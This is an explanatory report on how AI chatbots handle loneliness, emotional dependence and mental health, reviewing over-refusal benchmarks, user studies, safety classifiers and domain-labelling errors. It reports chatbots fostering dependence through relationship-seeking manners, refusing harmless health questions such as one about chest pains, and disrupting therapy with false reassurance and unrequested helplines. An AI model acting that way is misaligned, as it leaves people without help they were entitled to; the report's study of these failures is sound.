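A chatbot can relieve someone's loneliness each evening and still leave them lonelier over time. Suppose a person starts at 40 on a 100-point loneliness scale, and each conversation lowers their score by 6 points for the rest of the evening. Because they now talk to the chatbot instead of calling a friend, their starting score rises by one point a week. After seven weeks, they begin the evening at 47 and end it at 41, lonelier than before they first used the chatbot. A researcher who measured only one conversation would record the 6-point drop but miss the weekly rise.

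The relief also gives the person a reason to return. As they become lonelier, they want more of these conversations, which help for an evening but leave less time for anything that would help for longer. Not everyone gets into this cycle. Someone who talks to a chatbot after their friends have gone to bed, for example, isn't giving up time with them.

Kirk and colleagues point out that companies typically train models on people's reactions to single conversations. Because relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing at that stage, this training may reward it without taking into account what happens a month later.

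### What OpenAI counts as a failure

OpenAI separates emotional reliance from healthy engagement by looking for signs of exclusive attachment to the model. In its sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI, ChatGPT says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The company has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but published no results for them when it announced them.

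In OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, a model fails if its reply violates the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment, as judged by another AI model. The test measures what ChatGPT says to a user who seems dependent, so a user could become more dependent even if every reply passed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from older models, and the new model has to avoid following their example. This is a demanding test of whether a model can recover from a bad pattern, but it doesn't show whether the model would develop such a pattern itself over months of separate chats.

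OpenAI also estimates how often undesired replies occur in live use, and these estimates can disagree with its test results. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test conversations but better in live use, so the test score alone would give a misleading picture of it. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to do slightly worse on both, although the live result was uncertain.

Encouraging human contact is not enough to prevent reliance. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the text version of ChatGPT reminded people of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages, more often than the voice versions did. Yet for the same amount of use, people who typed were more dependent on the chatbot than people who spoke to it. Other differences between text and voice may explain the greater dependence, but the reminders didn't offset them.

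### When to do more

Most people who chat with an AI about their day need no intervention, so the default should be light, and the most promising one is a slightly less intimate manner for everyone. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants were most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, and the typical model released in 2025 was nearly as relationship-seeking. Participants found the more distant versions just as helpful and liked them better as the weeks passed. A company could make this change without identifying who is at risk.

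Break reminders also inconvenience users little, so a company can set a low threshold for them. Stronger steps need a better reason. Researchers quoted in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* suggest limiting session length and encouraging users to see people after an emotionally intense conversation. Their evidence comes from students who imagined using a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of whether a real user who reached a limit would turn to a friend or to another app.

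Hours of use are an obvious but crude trigger for stronger steps. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used ChatGPT the most. But a programmer may use a chatbot all day and still spend the evening with friends. Zhao and colleagues found that people who used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from giving it up, but people who had held an account for longer did.

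A better trigger is evidence that the chatbot is displacing other parts of the user's life. The user may mention cancelling plans to keep talking, losing sleep, no longer confiding in a partner, or trying and failing to cut down. By the time a user mentions any of these, some of the harm has already happened. After a long period of frequent personal conversation, a chatbot could therefore ask who else the user talks to, and keep the stronger steps for users whose answers suggest displacement.

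Many cases will still escape notice. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show emotional reliance in a given week, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked participants how they felt and found their dependency pattern in 23%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that mild dependence may be hard to detect in what people write. A system that checks each chat separately will detect even less, and someone who divides their time between two companies' chatbots may look like a moderate user of both.

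The people who most need stronger steps may also be hurt most by clumsy ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. If a company abruptly cuts such a person off, they may have nobody to turn to. Sudden coldness is also risky. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of participants who chose to say goodbye to the most distant version of the model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A chatbot can instead gradually become less intimate while it helps the person take a specific step towards other people, such as drafting a message to an old friend or finding a local group that meets that week.

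## What refusing harmless or distressed users costs

To set a sensible threshold, a company needs some idea of B, the harm that caution does to people who were in no danger. Researchers have mostly measured how often chatbots refuse harmless requests, because refusals are easier to measure than their consequences. Fewer have studied how a refusal affects someone who came for support.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

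XSTest, the 2024 test that Barmina and colleagues ran on PsychoSafe, includes 250 handwritten harmless requests, some of which use violent words figuratively. OR-Bench (2025) used a language model to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 similar but harmless ones. It found that models with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests (a correlation of 0.878).

Neither test covers health in any depth, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the OR-Bench method to it in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They collected 2,306 harmful health requests from existing safety tests and had a language model rewrite them as 39,886 borderline ones. Seven other models, all built to detect harmful content, then classified each prompt, and the test uses the 31,920 that at least four models classified as harmless. These prompts fall into seven categories, including self-harm (which covers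 disordered eating), drug abuse, medical misinformation and "mental abuse", meaning psychological manipulation. No category covers loneliness.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 models without a system prompt, then built a hard set of 1,000 prompts that at least 10 models had each refused. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused 81% of the hard set, more than any other model. GPT-5 refused 67%, and three of the Qwen models refused almost none.

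Few models refused harmful prompts often but harmless ones rarely. The GPT models rejected harmful requests most often, but they also rejected many harmless ones. The three permissive Qwen models rejected fewer harmful requests than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Four of the five specialised medical models refused less than 15% of the hard set but had weak safeguards.

Some of the refusals may have been right. People checked a sample of the original harmful requests to confirm their categories, but only AI models judged whether the rewritten versions were harmless. The instructions for rewriting were also to keep the original intention. One prompt, which 15 models refused, asked in very obscure language for a way to make skin images support an "illusory" story, and refusing that isn't obviously overcautious. When Zhang and colleagues had another model judge the intent behind the hard prompts,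 it labelled some of them malicious.

They also counted refusals by searching the replies for set phrases. A reply that declines part of a request and helps with the rest can therefore count as a refusal. This may be why GPT, Gemini and Claude models scored highly on both over-refusal and safe completion.

### Differences between domains

The table shows how often selected models refused prompts in the hard set. The averages in the last row come from the published results for all 30 models.

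| Model | Self-harm | Drug abuse | Unqualified medical advice | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 89% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 60% | 53% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 63% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 29% | 53% | 47% |
| Qwen-Max | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Average of 30 models | 41% | 40% | 43% | 42% |

The models' average refusal rates were similar across all seven categories, between 38% and 44%. This is partly because the hard set includes only prompts that at least 10 of the 30 models refused, so no category's average could be below 33%.

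The number of prompts in each category is more informative. Judging by the percentages, the hard set contains 71 prompts about self-harm, 75 about drugs and 267 about mental abuse. Zhang and colleagues aimed to balance the full test across categories, which would put about 143 of every 1,000 prompts in each. Harmless prompts about self-harm and drugs therefore seem to have led to widespread refusal less often than those about mental abuse, provided the hard set is a fair sample of the prompts that qualified.

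Individual models differed much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused prompts about self-harm and drugs nearly three times as often as requests for medical advice, while Gemini 3 Pro refused medical requests more often. With only 71 self-harm prompts, each refusal rate could be off by about 10 percentage points, but that is too little to explain such gaps. In practice, these models already had different thresholds for different topics. Nothing suggests that their makers based these thresholds on the harm at stake, since companies facing the same dangers ended up with opposite patterns.

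### More typical conversations

Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, tested models on conversations that nobody had written to provoke a refusal. The conversations came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 invented but realistic health conversations. A language model selected those that seemed to concern mental health, and three clinicians reviewed its selections, mixed with some it had rejected, without knowing which were which. A second round recovered some that the model had missed. At least two of the three clinicians considered each of the final 610 conversations relevant. The largest groups concern anxiety, psychiatric medication, and mental health around pregnancy and birth.

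Eighteen of the 20 models tested never refused. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of the 610 conversations (1.6%) and Claude Fable 5 refused three (0.5%). Across all 20 models, 13 of 12,200 replies were refusals, or about one in 940.

None of the 13 concerned suicide or eating disorders. Most of Opus 5's refusals involved psychiatric medication or people who presented themselves as clinicians. One clinician wanted definitions of the risks for a patient who might take an opioid, a benzodiazepine and a muscle relaxant together. Another user wanted to stop taking an anxiety medicine immediately and couldn't remember its name. Earlier replies had warned that stopping some of these medicines suddenly can be dangerous, but when the user asked whether it was safe, Opus 5 gave no reply. It also gave no reply to a man who asked whether he should see a doctor about chest pains.

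Fable 5's three refusals all concerned Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions, and its biology safeguards may have caused them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

### Why the two tests disagree

At least four models took both tests, so the difference in results isn't just a matter of newer models being less cautious.

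| Model | Refused in the Health-ORSC-Bench hard set | Refused in HealthBench-Psych |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 0% |

The main reason is the choice of prompts. Suppose a chatbot refuses half of all borderline requests and nothing else, and one request in 500 is borderline. Its refusal rate would be 50% on a test made only of borderline requests and 0.1% on a test of typical requests. Both figures would be correct, but the first test is better for finding faults and comparing models, while the second gives a better idea of how often users meet a refusal.

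The two studies also counted different things. Flathers and colleagues counted only empty replies that the company's system had marked as refusals. If a model wrote that it couldn't help, or changed the subject, they counted that as an answer, though it would probably have scored badly. The models with zero recorded refusals may therefore still have turned users away.

HealthBench-Psych is also too small to compare domains. Only 19 of its conversations concern suicide or self-harm. A chatbot that refused a tenth of such conversations would have about a one-in-seven chance of refusing none of the 19.

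The quality of the answers may matter more than the refusals. Doctors listed the points a good reply to each conversation should earn, and the best model earned only 63% of them. Leaving out the refused conversations would raise Opus 5's score only from 62.0% to 63.1%.

Companies also report that over-refusal is rare. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Fable 5. It also reported some worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, which it said updates to the system prompt had largely fixed. In July, it reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, yet Opus 5 refused most often in HealthBench-Psych. Anthropic may have tested Opus 5 without the classifiers that screen customers' requests, as it did in its long-conversation tests of Fable 5.1, which could explain the difference.

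By September, the main problem reported was too little caution. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, a sister model of Fable 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update, includes MentalHealthBench among its health tests.

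A low refusal rate can still affect many people. With its system prompt, Fable 5.1 declined 0.34% of benign requests overall. At that rate, a chatbot that received 10 million benign requests a week would decline 34,000 of them.

The harm also varies widely between refusals. A psychiatrist who can't get a template for her notes loses a few minutes, but the man with chest pains or someone about to take a dangerous combination of drugs could be harmed far more. A refusal rate counts all of these equally, so it can't be used to estimate B.

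### How users and clinicians see refusals

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Their broad definition of refusal includes replies that steer the conversation to another topic.

Survey participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological impact on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' ratings averaged 4.07, almost exactly the midpoint, and the users' averaged 3.64. This gap is small relative to the spread of the ratings (standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.92), and in a sample of 53 it could easily be due to chance. Together, the two groups expected worse effects in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07).

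These ratings are opinions about other people's experiences, and only 13 of the 32 users had ever been refused when seeking support. Most of the descriptions came from news stories and Reddit, where people are more likely to write about bad experiences than good ones. The participants were all volunteers from the United States, who may have had unusually strong views. Tang and colleagues acknowledge these biases and did not try to estimate how common harmful refusals are.

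The interviews are more useful for understanding how a refusal can hurt. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt patronised and began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said. A disabled woman said that suggestions to take a walk outside had upset her. Clinicians worried most that users who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

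Some users changed their minds later. One was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and felt he was losing a friend, but later thought it had been right. But he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. For people without such access, a referral can amount to a refusal with no other help. Another user moved to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her, so one company's strict threshold may send people to a competitor with a looser one.

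The interviews also suggest that gentler refusals can have a drawback. One woman preferred a blunt refusal to a soft one, because she could at least tell that something she said had triggered a rule. Soft refusals made this harder to notice because they seemed to continue the conversation, and over time she came to trust the chatbot's ordinary replies less. Safe completion may have the same drawback if the chatbot doesn't say that it is leaving something out.

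Even so, the clinicians generally supported sending people in crisis to human help, because they couldn't predict what a chatbot would say or how the person would take it. One pointed out that therapists also upset clients when they have to report a suicide risk, but can usually repair the relationship afterwards, which she doubted a chatbot could do.

Both groups wanted chatbots to recognise degrees of risk before refusing. Users mostly wanted the chatbot to ask a clarifying question first. Clinicians described stepped assessments, in which concern rises if a person has a plan, then if they have the means to carry it out, then if they have made a previous attempt. This approach is close to a person-calibrated policy, and it avoids the main weakness of clinical risk levels as long as companies don't use it to predict who will die.

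Participants also suggested ways to make refusals less painful. The chatbot could explain its limits before anyone confides in it, and say that a refusal is due to those limits, not to anything the user did. After refusing, it could let the person keep talking and offer a choice of local services. None of these changes requires a different threshold for refusing, so a company could adopt them under any of the three policies.

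### Sudden endings and attachment

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a refusal can do a distinct kind of harm, which they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm", to people who have become attached to a chatbot. A person confides in a chatbot that seems warm and attentive, and begins to feel safe with it. Then something they disclose triggers a safety rule, and the chatbot replies with a scripted message or ends the conversation. The person experiences this as rejection when they most need support, and may become less willing to seek help from anyone.

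The argument relies on an analogy with therapy. Professional ethics forbid therapists from dropping a client suddenly, because this can cause distress and revive earlier experiences of abandonment. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot isn't a therapist, but they think people can form a similar bond with a chatbot.

The paper is a viewpoint, and its only data is one anonymised social media post, whose author described losing a chatbot's "unconditional empathy" when a safety warning interrupted. It calls for research to test the idea. In the closest experimental evidence, Kirk and colleagues found that people felt worse more often after saying goodbye to the most distant version of a model, though the experiment tested a cold manner rather than a refusal.

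If Ni and Yang are right, the harm of a refusal depends on how attached the person is to the chatbot as well as on the topic. The same scripted message might annoy someone who opened the chatbot five minutes ago but seriously hurt someone who has talked to it every night for a year. This supports considering the person when deciding how to refuse, even where a firm rule determines what to withhold.

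They propose a gradual transition. The chatbot would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain in plain language that a rule limits what it can do, and offer two to four safe options, such as writing to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It would also make clear that the limit isn't the user's fault. The proposal's weakness is that the chatbot would also match the user's emotion, speak of a partnership and invite them to come back. Those habits may soften a refusal, but they could strengthen the attachment that makes refusals painful.

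### Caution in the middle of therapy

A chatbot can also fail someone by comforting them. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory in detail and then discuss it with a therapist. The treatment is meant to be uncomfortable, and a therapist who calms the patient too early interrupts the process that is supposed to help.

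In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four models 250 scenarios from this treatment at four levels of severity. Three AI models graded the replies. Nearly all the replies acknowledged what the patient had said, with scores of about 0.91 to 1.00. But at the highest severity, scores for therapeutic appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three of the four models. Two models scored zero for following the treatment's protocol.

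The models tried to calm patients during the exposure, gave false reassurance and inserted crisis helplines into controlled exercises.

A second experiment used exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a person examines a distressing thought and works out a more balanced one. When the researchers made the scenarios more severe, one model's task completion rate fell from 92% to 71%. Another model's score for keeping safety messages from interfering with the exercise fell from 0.99 to 0.61.

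Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, in particular reinforcement learning based on people's preferences. The behaviour fits that explanation, but comparing four finished models across levels of severity can't establish it. The models may instead lack information about how exposure therapy works, or may imitate the human habit of comforting someone who is upset. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model that differ only in their safety training, as Yuan and colleagues did for safe completion.

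Less safety training wouldn't necessarily help either. When Goel and colleagues suppressed refusals in their experiment, more of the replies were faulty. A model that had learned the steps of exposure therapy might do better while staying just as cautious elsewhere.

The results also apply only to a narrow setting. Interrupting an exercise that a therapist has planned is a mistake, but a general-purpose chatbot usually can't tell whether a therapist is involved. If someone alone at night begins to relive an assault while talking to ChatGPT, calming them down and mentioning a helpline may be the right response. That reply can be over-cautious in a treatment app, so a company that builds one on a general model may need different rules for it.

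### What happens after a refusal

None of these studies links a refusal to the person's later health. Tang and colleagues recorded what people remembered and expected, Suhas and colleagues graded text, and the over-refusal tests involved no users. The studies therefore can't show whether someone who was refused slept worse, drank more, called a helpline or recovered sooner because they turned to a friend.

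Companies could study how restricting answers affects users without refusing anyone they would otherwise have answered. When a classifier restricts answers to messages that score above a threshold, users whose messages score just above it should be much like those whose messages score just below. With users' consent, a company could ask both groups a month later about their distress and whether they had sought help. If the groups differ, the restriction is a likely cause.

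It could also randomly vary the wording of refusals it would give anyway, for example by comparing a scripted message with the gradual transition that Ni and Yang propose. Most such studies couldn't detect an effect on deaths, because suicides and overdoses are too rare, but they could show whether people who get a refusal go on to contact a doctor, try another chatbot or stop telling anyone how they feel.

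## What happens when the system misjudges the domain

Matching safety rules to the stakes of each domain helps only if the chatbot applies the rule for the right domain. A careful rule on eating disorders doesn't help someone who has one if the system mistakes their question for one about fitness. The best argument for a single rule is that it gives the system fewer distinctions to get wrong.

### Kinds of error

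A system can easily mistake an eating disorder for an interest in fitness, because the two produce similar questions. Pucci and colleagues suggest that training data may contribute. Models learn partly from forums and social media where people treat disordered eating as normal, so they may repeat it as ordinary nutrition advice. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When the models they tested saw only a question, with no user profile, they did best at not helping people hide their symptoms, a request that sounds suspicious. They did worst at giving general health advice and at not encouraging disordered behaviour, where the request may be for something as ordinary as a meal plan.

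A conversation can also belong to several domains. OpenAI notes that some ChatGPT users show signs of more than one type of risk. Suppose a man writes that he has been drinking every night since his divorce and that his children would be better off without him. A system limited to one label might choose alcohol and give him sensible advice on cutting down without asking about suicide.

A system can identify the right domain and still misjudge the severity. When Peart and colleagues scattered hints of distress through a conversation, GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of cases but responded as strongly as the support workers wanted in only 3%.

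Finally, a label can go out of date. Someone might begin by saying that weekends are lonely, mention a few days later that they have stopped sleeping, and then say they see no reason to plan for the summer. If the system keeps the label "loneliness", it may still be suggesting local clubs when it should be asking about suicide.

### How often a flag is right

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of these users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). For every million users, it would produce these results.

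| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of planning or intent | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| No such signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags, or 12.5%, are correct. If a company sets a threshold of 1% for gently asking whether someone is safe and 20% for a more intrusive step, such as contacting a relative, a flag alone justifies asking but not the intrusive step. By the threshold formula, acting on a flag is worthwhile only if H is more than seven times B.

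A flag from an equally accurate classifier is less likely to be right when the problem is rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at that rate only 6% of flags would be right. The figure also depends on whether the system assesses users or single messages. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so if the classifier checked single messages with the same accuracy, 4.5% of its flags would be right. A company that responded identically to every flag would therefore be acting on quite different probabilities of risk.

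These figures are rough. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and some of the 9,985 people "wrongly" flagged may be suicidal without having said so. But the number of false alarms limits what a company can do with the flags. OpenAI's 0.15% came to about a million people, so at ChatGPT's scale the hypothetical classifier would raise more than seven million flags a week, far too many for staff to read.

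The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on specificity, which can fall sharply when a classifier is used on unfamiliar messages. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter made by Verily, a health technology company. On Verily's own 1,800 simulated messages, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. On 794 messages from another dataset, its sensitivity barely changed, but its specificity fell to 85.9%. If 0.15% of messages indicated a crisis, about 16% of the filter's flags would be correct at 99.2% specificity, but only about 1% at 85.9%.

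### The formal case for a single rule

If a company applies the same rule in every domain, a system that mistakes a conversation about drugs for one about self-harm will still treat the user the same way. Under a domain-calibrated policy, that mistake means the user gets a rule written for a different problem.

Let m be the share of conversations that the system puts in the wrong domain. Let G be the average gain, compared with a single rule, when the system applies the right domain's rule. Let L be the average loss when it applies the wrong one. Calibration is better only if

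(1 − m)G > mL

which is the same as

m < G / (G + L).

If a right label does 10 units of good (G) and a wrong label does 40 units of harm (L), the system does more good than harm only when it mislabels fewer than 20% of conversations. The limit is 50% if L equals G, and 1% if L is 99 times G.

This is the strongest formal argument for uniformity, because it applies even if the company has written an ideal rule for every domain. It doesn't assume that the domains are equally dangerous, so supporters of calibration can't answer it just by showing that they differ.

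However, a single rule makes confusing one domain with another harmless only if the rule covers both. It wouldn't protect a person whose eating disorder the system mistakes for a fitness plan unless the company applied the rule to every conversation about food and exercise.

The formula also treats all wrong labels as equally harmful, though some do much more harm than others. Suppose a system mislabels 25 conversations in every 100, which is above the 20% limit. It applies a rule that is too strict in 20 of them, at a loss of 5 each, and one that is too lax in the other five, at a loss of 40 each. The total loss is 300, but the 75 correct labels gain 750, so calibration still does better than a single rule. A company therefore needs to know which mistakes its system makes as well as how many.

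This can also count against calibration. People who hide an eating disorder are especially likely to be mislabeled, and a lax rule may also harm them most. If so, an estimate of L based on typical users would be too low.

### How well systems recognise a domain

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked four experts and three language models to label each of 206 messages as one of six kinds of crisis or as no crisis. The six kinds were suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking.

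The best model, GPT-4o mini, chose the same label as an expert 73.6% of the time on average, while two experts chose the same label about 66% of the time. After adjusting for chance agreement, the scores were 0.645 between the model and experts and 0.553 between experts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

If every disagreement with an expert were the model's mistake, m would be about 26%, which is above the 20% limit for calibration to be worthwhile in the example. But the experts would do worse on the same test. Experts don't agree on a label for some messages, so no system could get m close to zero by this measure.

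Most of the confusion was about whether a message showed a crisis, and experts and the model rarely confused one type of crisis with another. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. Risk-taking caused similar disagreement. A rule that treated all crises alike would have prevented few of these errors, which weakens the formal case for a single rule.

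The study had no category for eating disorders or loneliness, so it can't show how often systems miss them. Nelson and colleagues did include eating disorders. The table shows the share of simulated crisis messages in four domains that Verily's filter labelled correctly, and the share that two general-purpose filters flagged for any reason.

| Domain | Verily | OpenAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
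| Suicide | 94% | 68% | 76% |
| Self-harm | 94% | 70% | 84% |
| Substance misuse | 94% | 35% | 91% |
| Eating disorders | 88% | 27% | 58% |

All three filters did worst on eating disorders. Verily's filter missed only nine crisis messages, and its scores imply that five of them were about eating disorders. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the other two filters were not designed to cover all these domains.

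Verily's filter can give a message several labels, which suits people with several problems. Of the 898 messages it flagged, 88 (9.8%) had at least one wrong label. If m were 9.8%, calibration would be worthwhile unless a wrong label did more than nine times as much harm as a right one did good. About two-thirds of the individual errors were extra labels, which may make the chatbot too cautious but are less likely than other errors to leave someone unprotected.

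Real messages would probably be harder to label. About 91% of the simulated crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, and the filter judged each message alone. Verily funded the study, and eight of the nine authors work for the company and own shares in it.

Recognising a domain doesn't guarantee a suitable answer. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o mini classified a question about injury and pain as a sign of self-harm. When the same model received the question as a chatbot, it gave a medical explanation without asking why the user wanted to know. Asking a model to classify a message before it replies may therefore reveal a danger it would otherwise overlook.

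### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Most of these tests used invented or collected messages. Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. The users had agreed to share their data for research. Most of the authors work for Ash's maker.

A language model read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found that the classifier had missed signs of risk in 80. In 77 of those 80, Ash's conversational model had offered crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-injury, and in one the user had written only the ambiguous abbreviation "SH".

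One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote in this code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered help. This is good evidence for using more than one layer of protection.

Because the judge might have missed some cases too, clinicians reviewed another 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing which ones it had flagged. They found signs of risk in six (1%). The judge had flagged all six and five others, so 54.5% of its flags were correct. That is much better than 12.5%, largely because risk was more common in conversations with a mental health app. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, but with so few cases, its true rate of doing so could be as low as 54%.

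The audit covered only suicide and self-injury, which was also Ash's best domain on a benchmark with ten prompts in each of three domains. The table shows how often selected models gave a potentially harmful answer when tested without the safeguards of their finished products.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 31.0% |
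| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.1% |

Ash's failure rate for eating disorders was about 20 times its rate for suicide and self-harm, but the audit doesn't show how Ash handles them in real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that auditing another domain would require new instructions for the judge and separate checks by clinicians. In a version of the benchmark meant to weaken the safeguards, Ash's failure rate for suicide and self-harm also rose, to 10%.

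### Reading the whole conversation

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that 0.15% of users are suicidal, and that each of five signs, such as poor sleep or withdrawal from friends, is three times as common among them as among everyone else. Someone who shows one sign has a 0.4% chance of being suicidal. If the signs are independent, someone who shows all five has a 27% chance. A system that considers each sign separately would never reach a 1% threshold, but a system that combines them would pass a 20% one. (The true figure would be lower, because people who sleep badly often have some of the other signs too.)

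Checking every message separately also produces more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of harmless conversations that contain 50 messages. A company might respond by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier would then miss even more people who reveal their distress gradually.

The support workers who advised Peart and colleagues wanted almost the same response whether the hints came together or far apart, but most of the models responded quite differently in the two cases. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge the user's distress in 1% of conversations when all the hints were in one message, and in 57% when they were scattered. Professionals can make the same mistake. Peart and colleagues cite six domestic homicide reviews in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently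 if someone had considered earlier assessments together.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests should follow a conversation from turn to turn instead of grading only the final reply. A tester would record when warning signs first appeared, whether the chatbot challenged or encouraged a harmful belief, and whether its caution lasted. This would show whether the chatbot took three messages or thirty to detect that a user's loneliness had turned into despair.

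Morrin and colleagues also warn that a transcript can't reliably reveal someone's mental state. Two people may write similar things when one is calm and the other is close to a crisis, and some of the patients at highest risk say very little. They therefore recommend asking people after a conversation how certain they feel about their beliefs and whether they want to keep talking, then following up on their sleep and behaviour. Their paper is a viewpoint that gives reasons for such tests but reports no trial of them.

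Some researchers already test whole conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) uses simulated users at four levels of suicide risk, including none, who also differ in how openly they disclose it. This design can reveal when a chatbot treats the risk as more or less severe than it is. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compares when a classifier first detects a risk with when a clinician does. Either test would give a company more useful information about a drifting conversation than a score for the last message.

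Testing a model on long conversations is not enough by itself, because the danger in them may still be obvious. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 models stayed more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, and its examples were users who asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. A model could do well on that test and still fail to notice a user at risk who never asks for anything dangerous.

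### Asking when the label is uncertain

The chatbot could ask a question to find out which rule applies. Suppose it asks each of the 11,410 people flagged in the earlier example whether they are thinking about suicide. If 80% of those at risk say yes, along with 2% of the others, about 1,340 people will say yes, and 85% of them will be at risk, compared with 12.5% of everyone flagged.

A "no" would be much less informative. About 2.8% of the people who gave that answer (285 of roughly 10,070) would still be at risk, which is above a 1% threshold, so the chatbot should stay alert after a denial. Asking would probably work less well for eating disorders, because some people who have an eating disorder sincerely believe they are well.

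Chatbots may also need explicit instructions to ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could often recognise an ambiguous question but rarely asked what the user meant. Between 80% and 95% of their responses gave an answer instead. The study used general questions, so the results may differ for mental health, where developers have trained some models to ask about safety.

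A company can use the system prompt to tell a chatbot to ask one question when the missing information would change whether it should answer, refuse or redirect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions of this kind. But as its title indicates, system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, and do less to help it tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Telling a model to be careful may therefore only make it refuse more readily. Asking the user a question can do more, because the reply gives the model information it didn't have.

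### Choosing the stricter rule

If a question doesn't make the domain clear, the chatbot could apply the stricter of the possible rules. For example, when it can't tell whether someone has an eating disorder or is training for a race, it could leave out calorie targets and still discuss balanced meals. This reduces the harm from misjudging the domain, because the most harmful mistakes usually come from applying too lax a rule.

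The remedy works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times and treated agreement between the runs as a sign of confidence. This is a reasonable way to sort cases for review, but a model can repeat the same mistake across runs. On the scale described earlier, GPT-4o mini's agreement with its own repeated labels was 0.94, while its agreement with experts was 0.645. A system that relied on consistency alone would often assign high confidence to labels that experts disagreed with.

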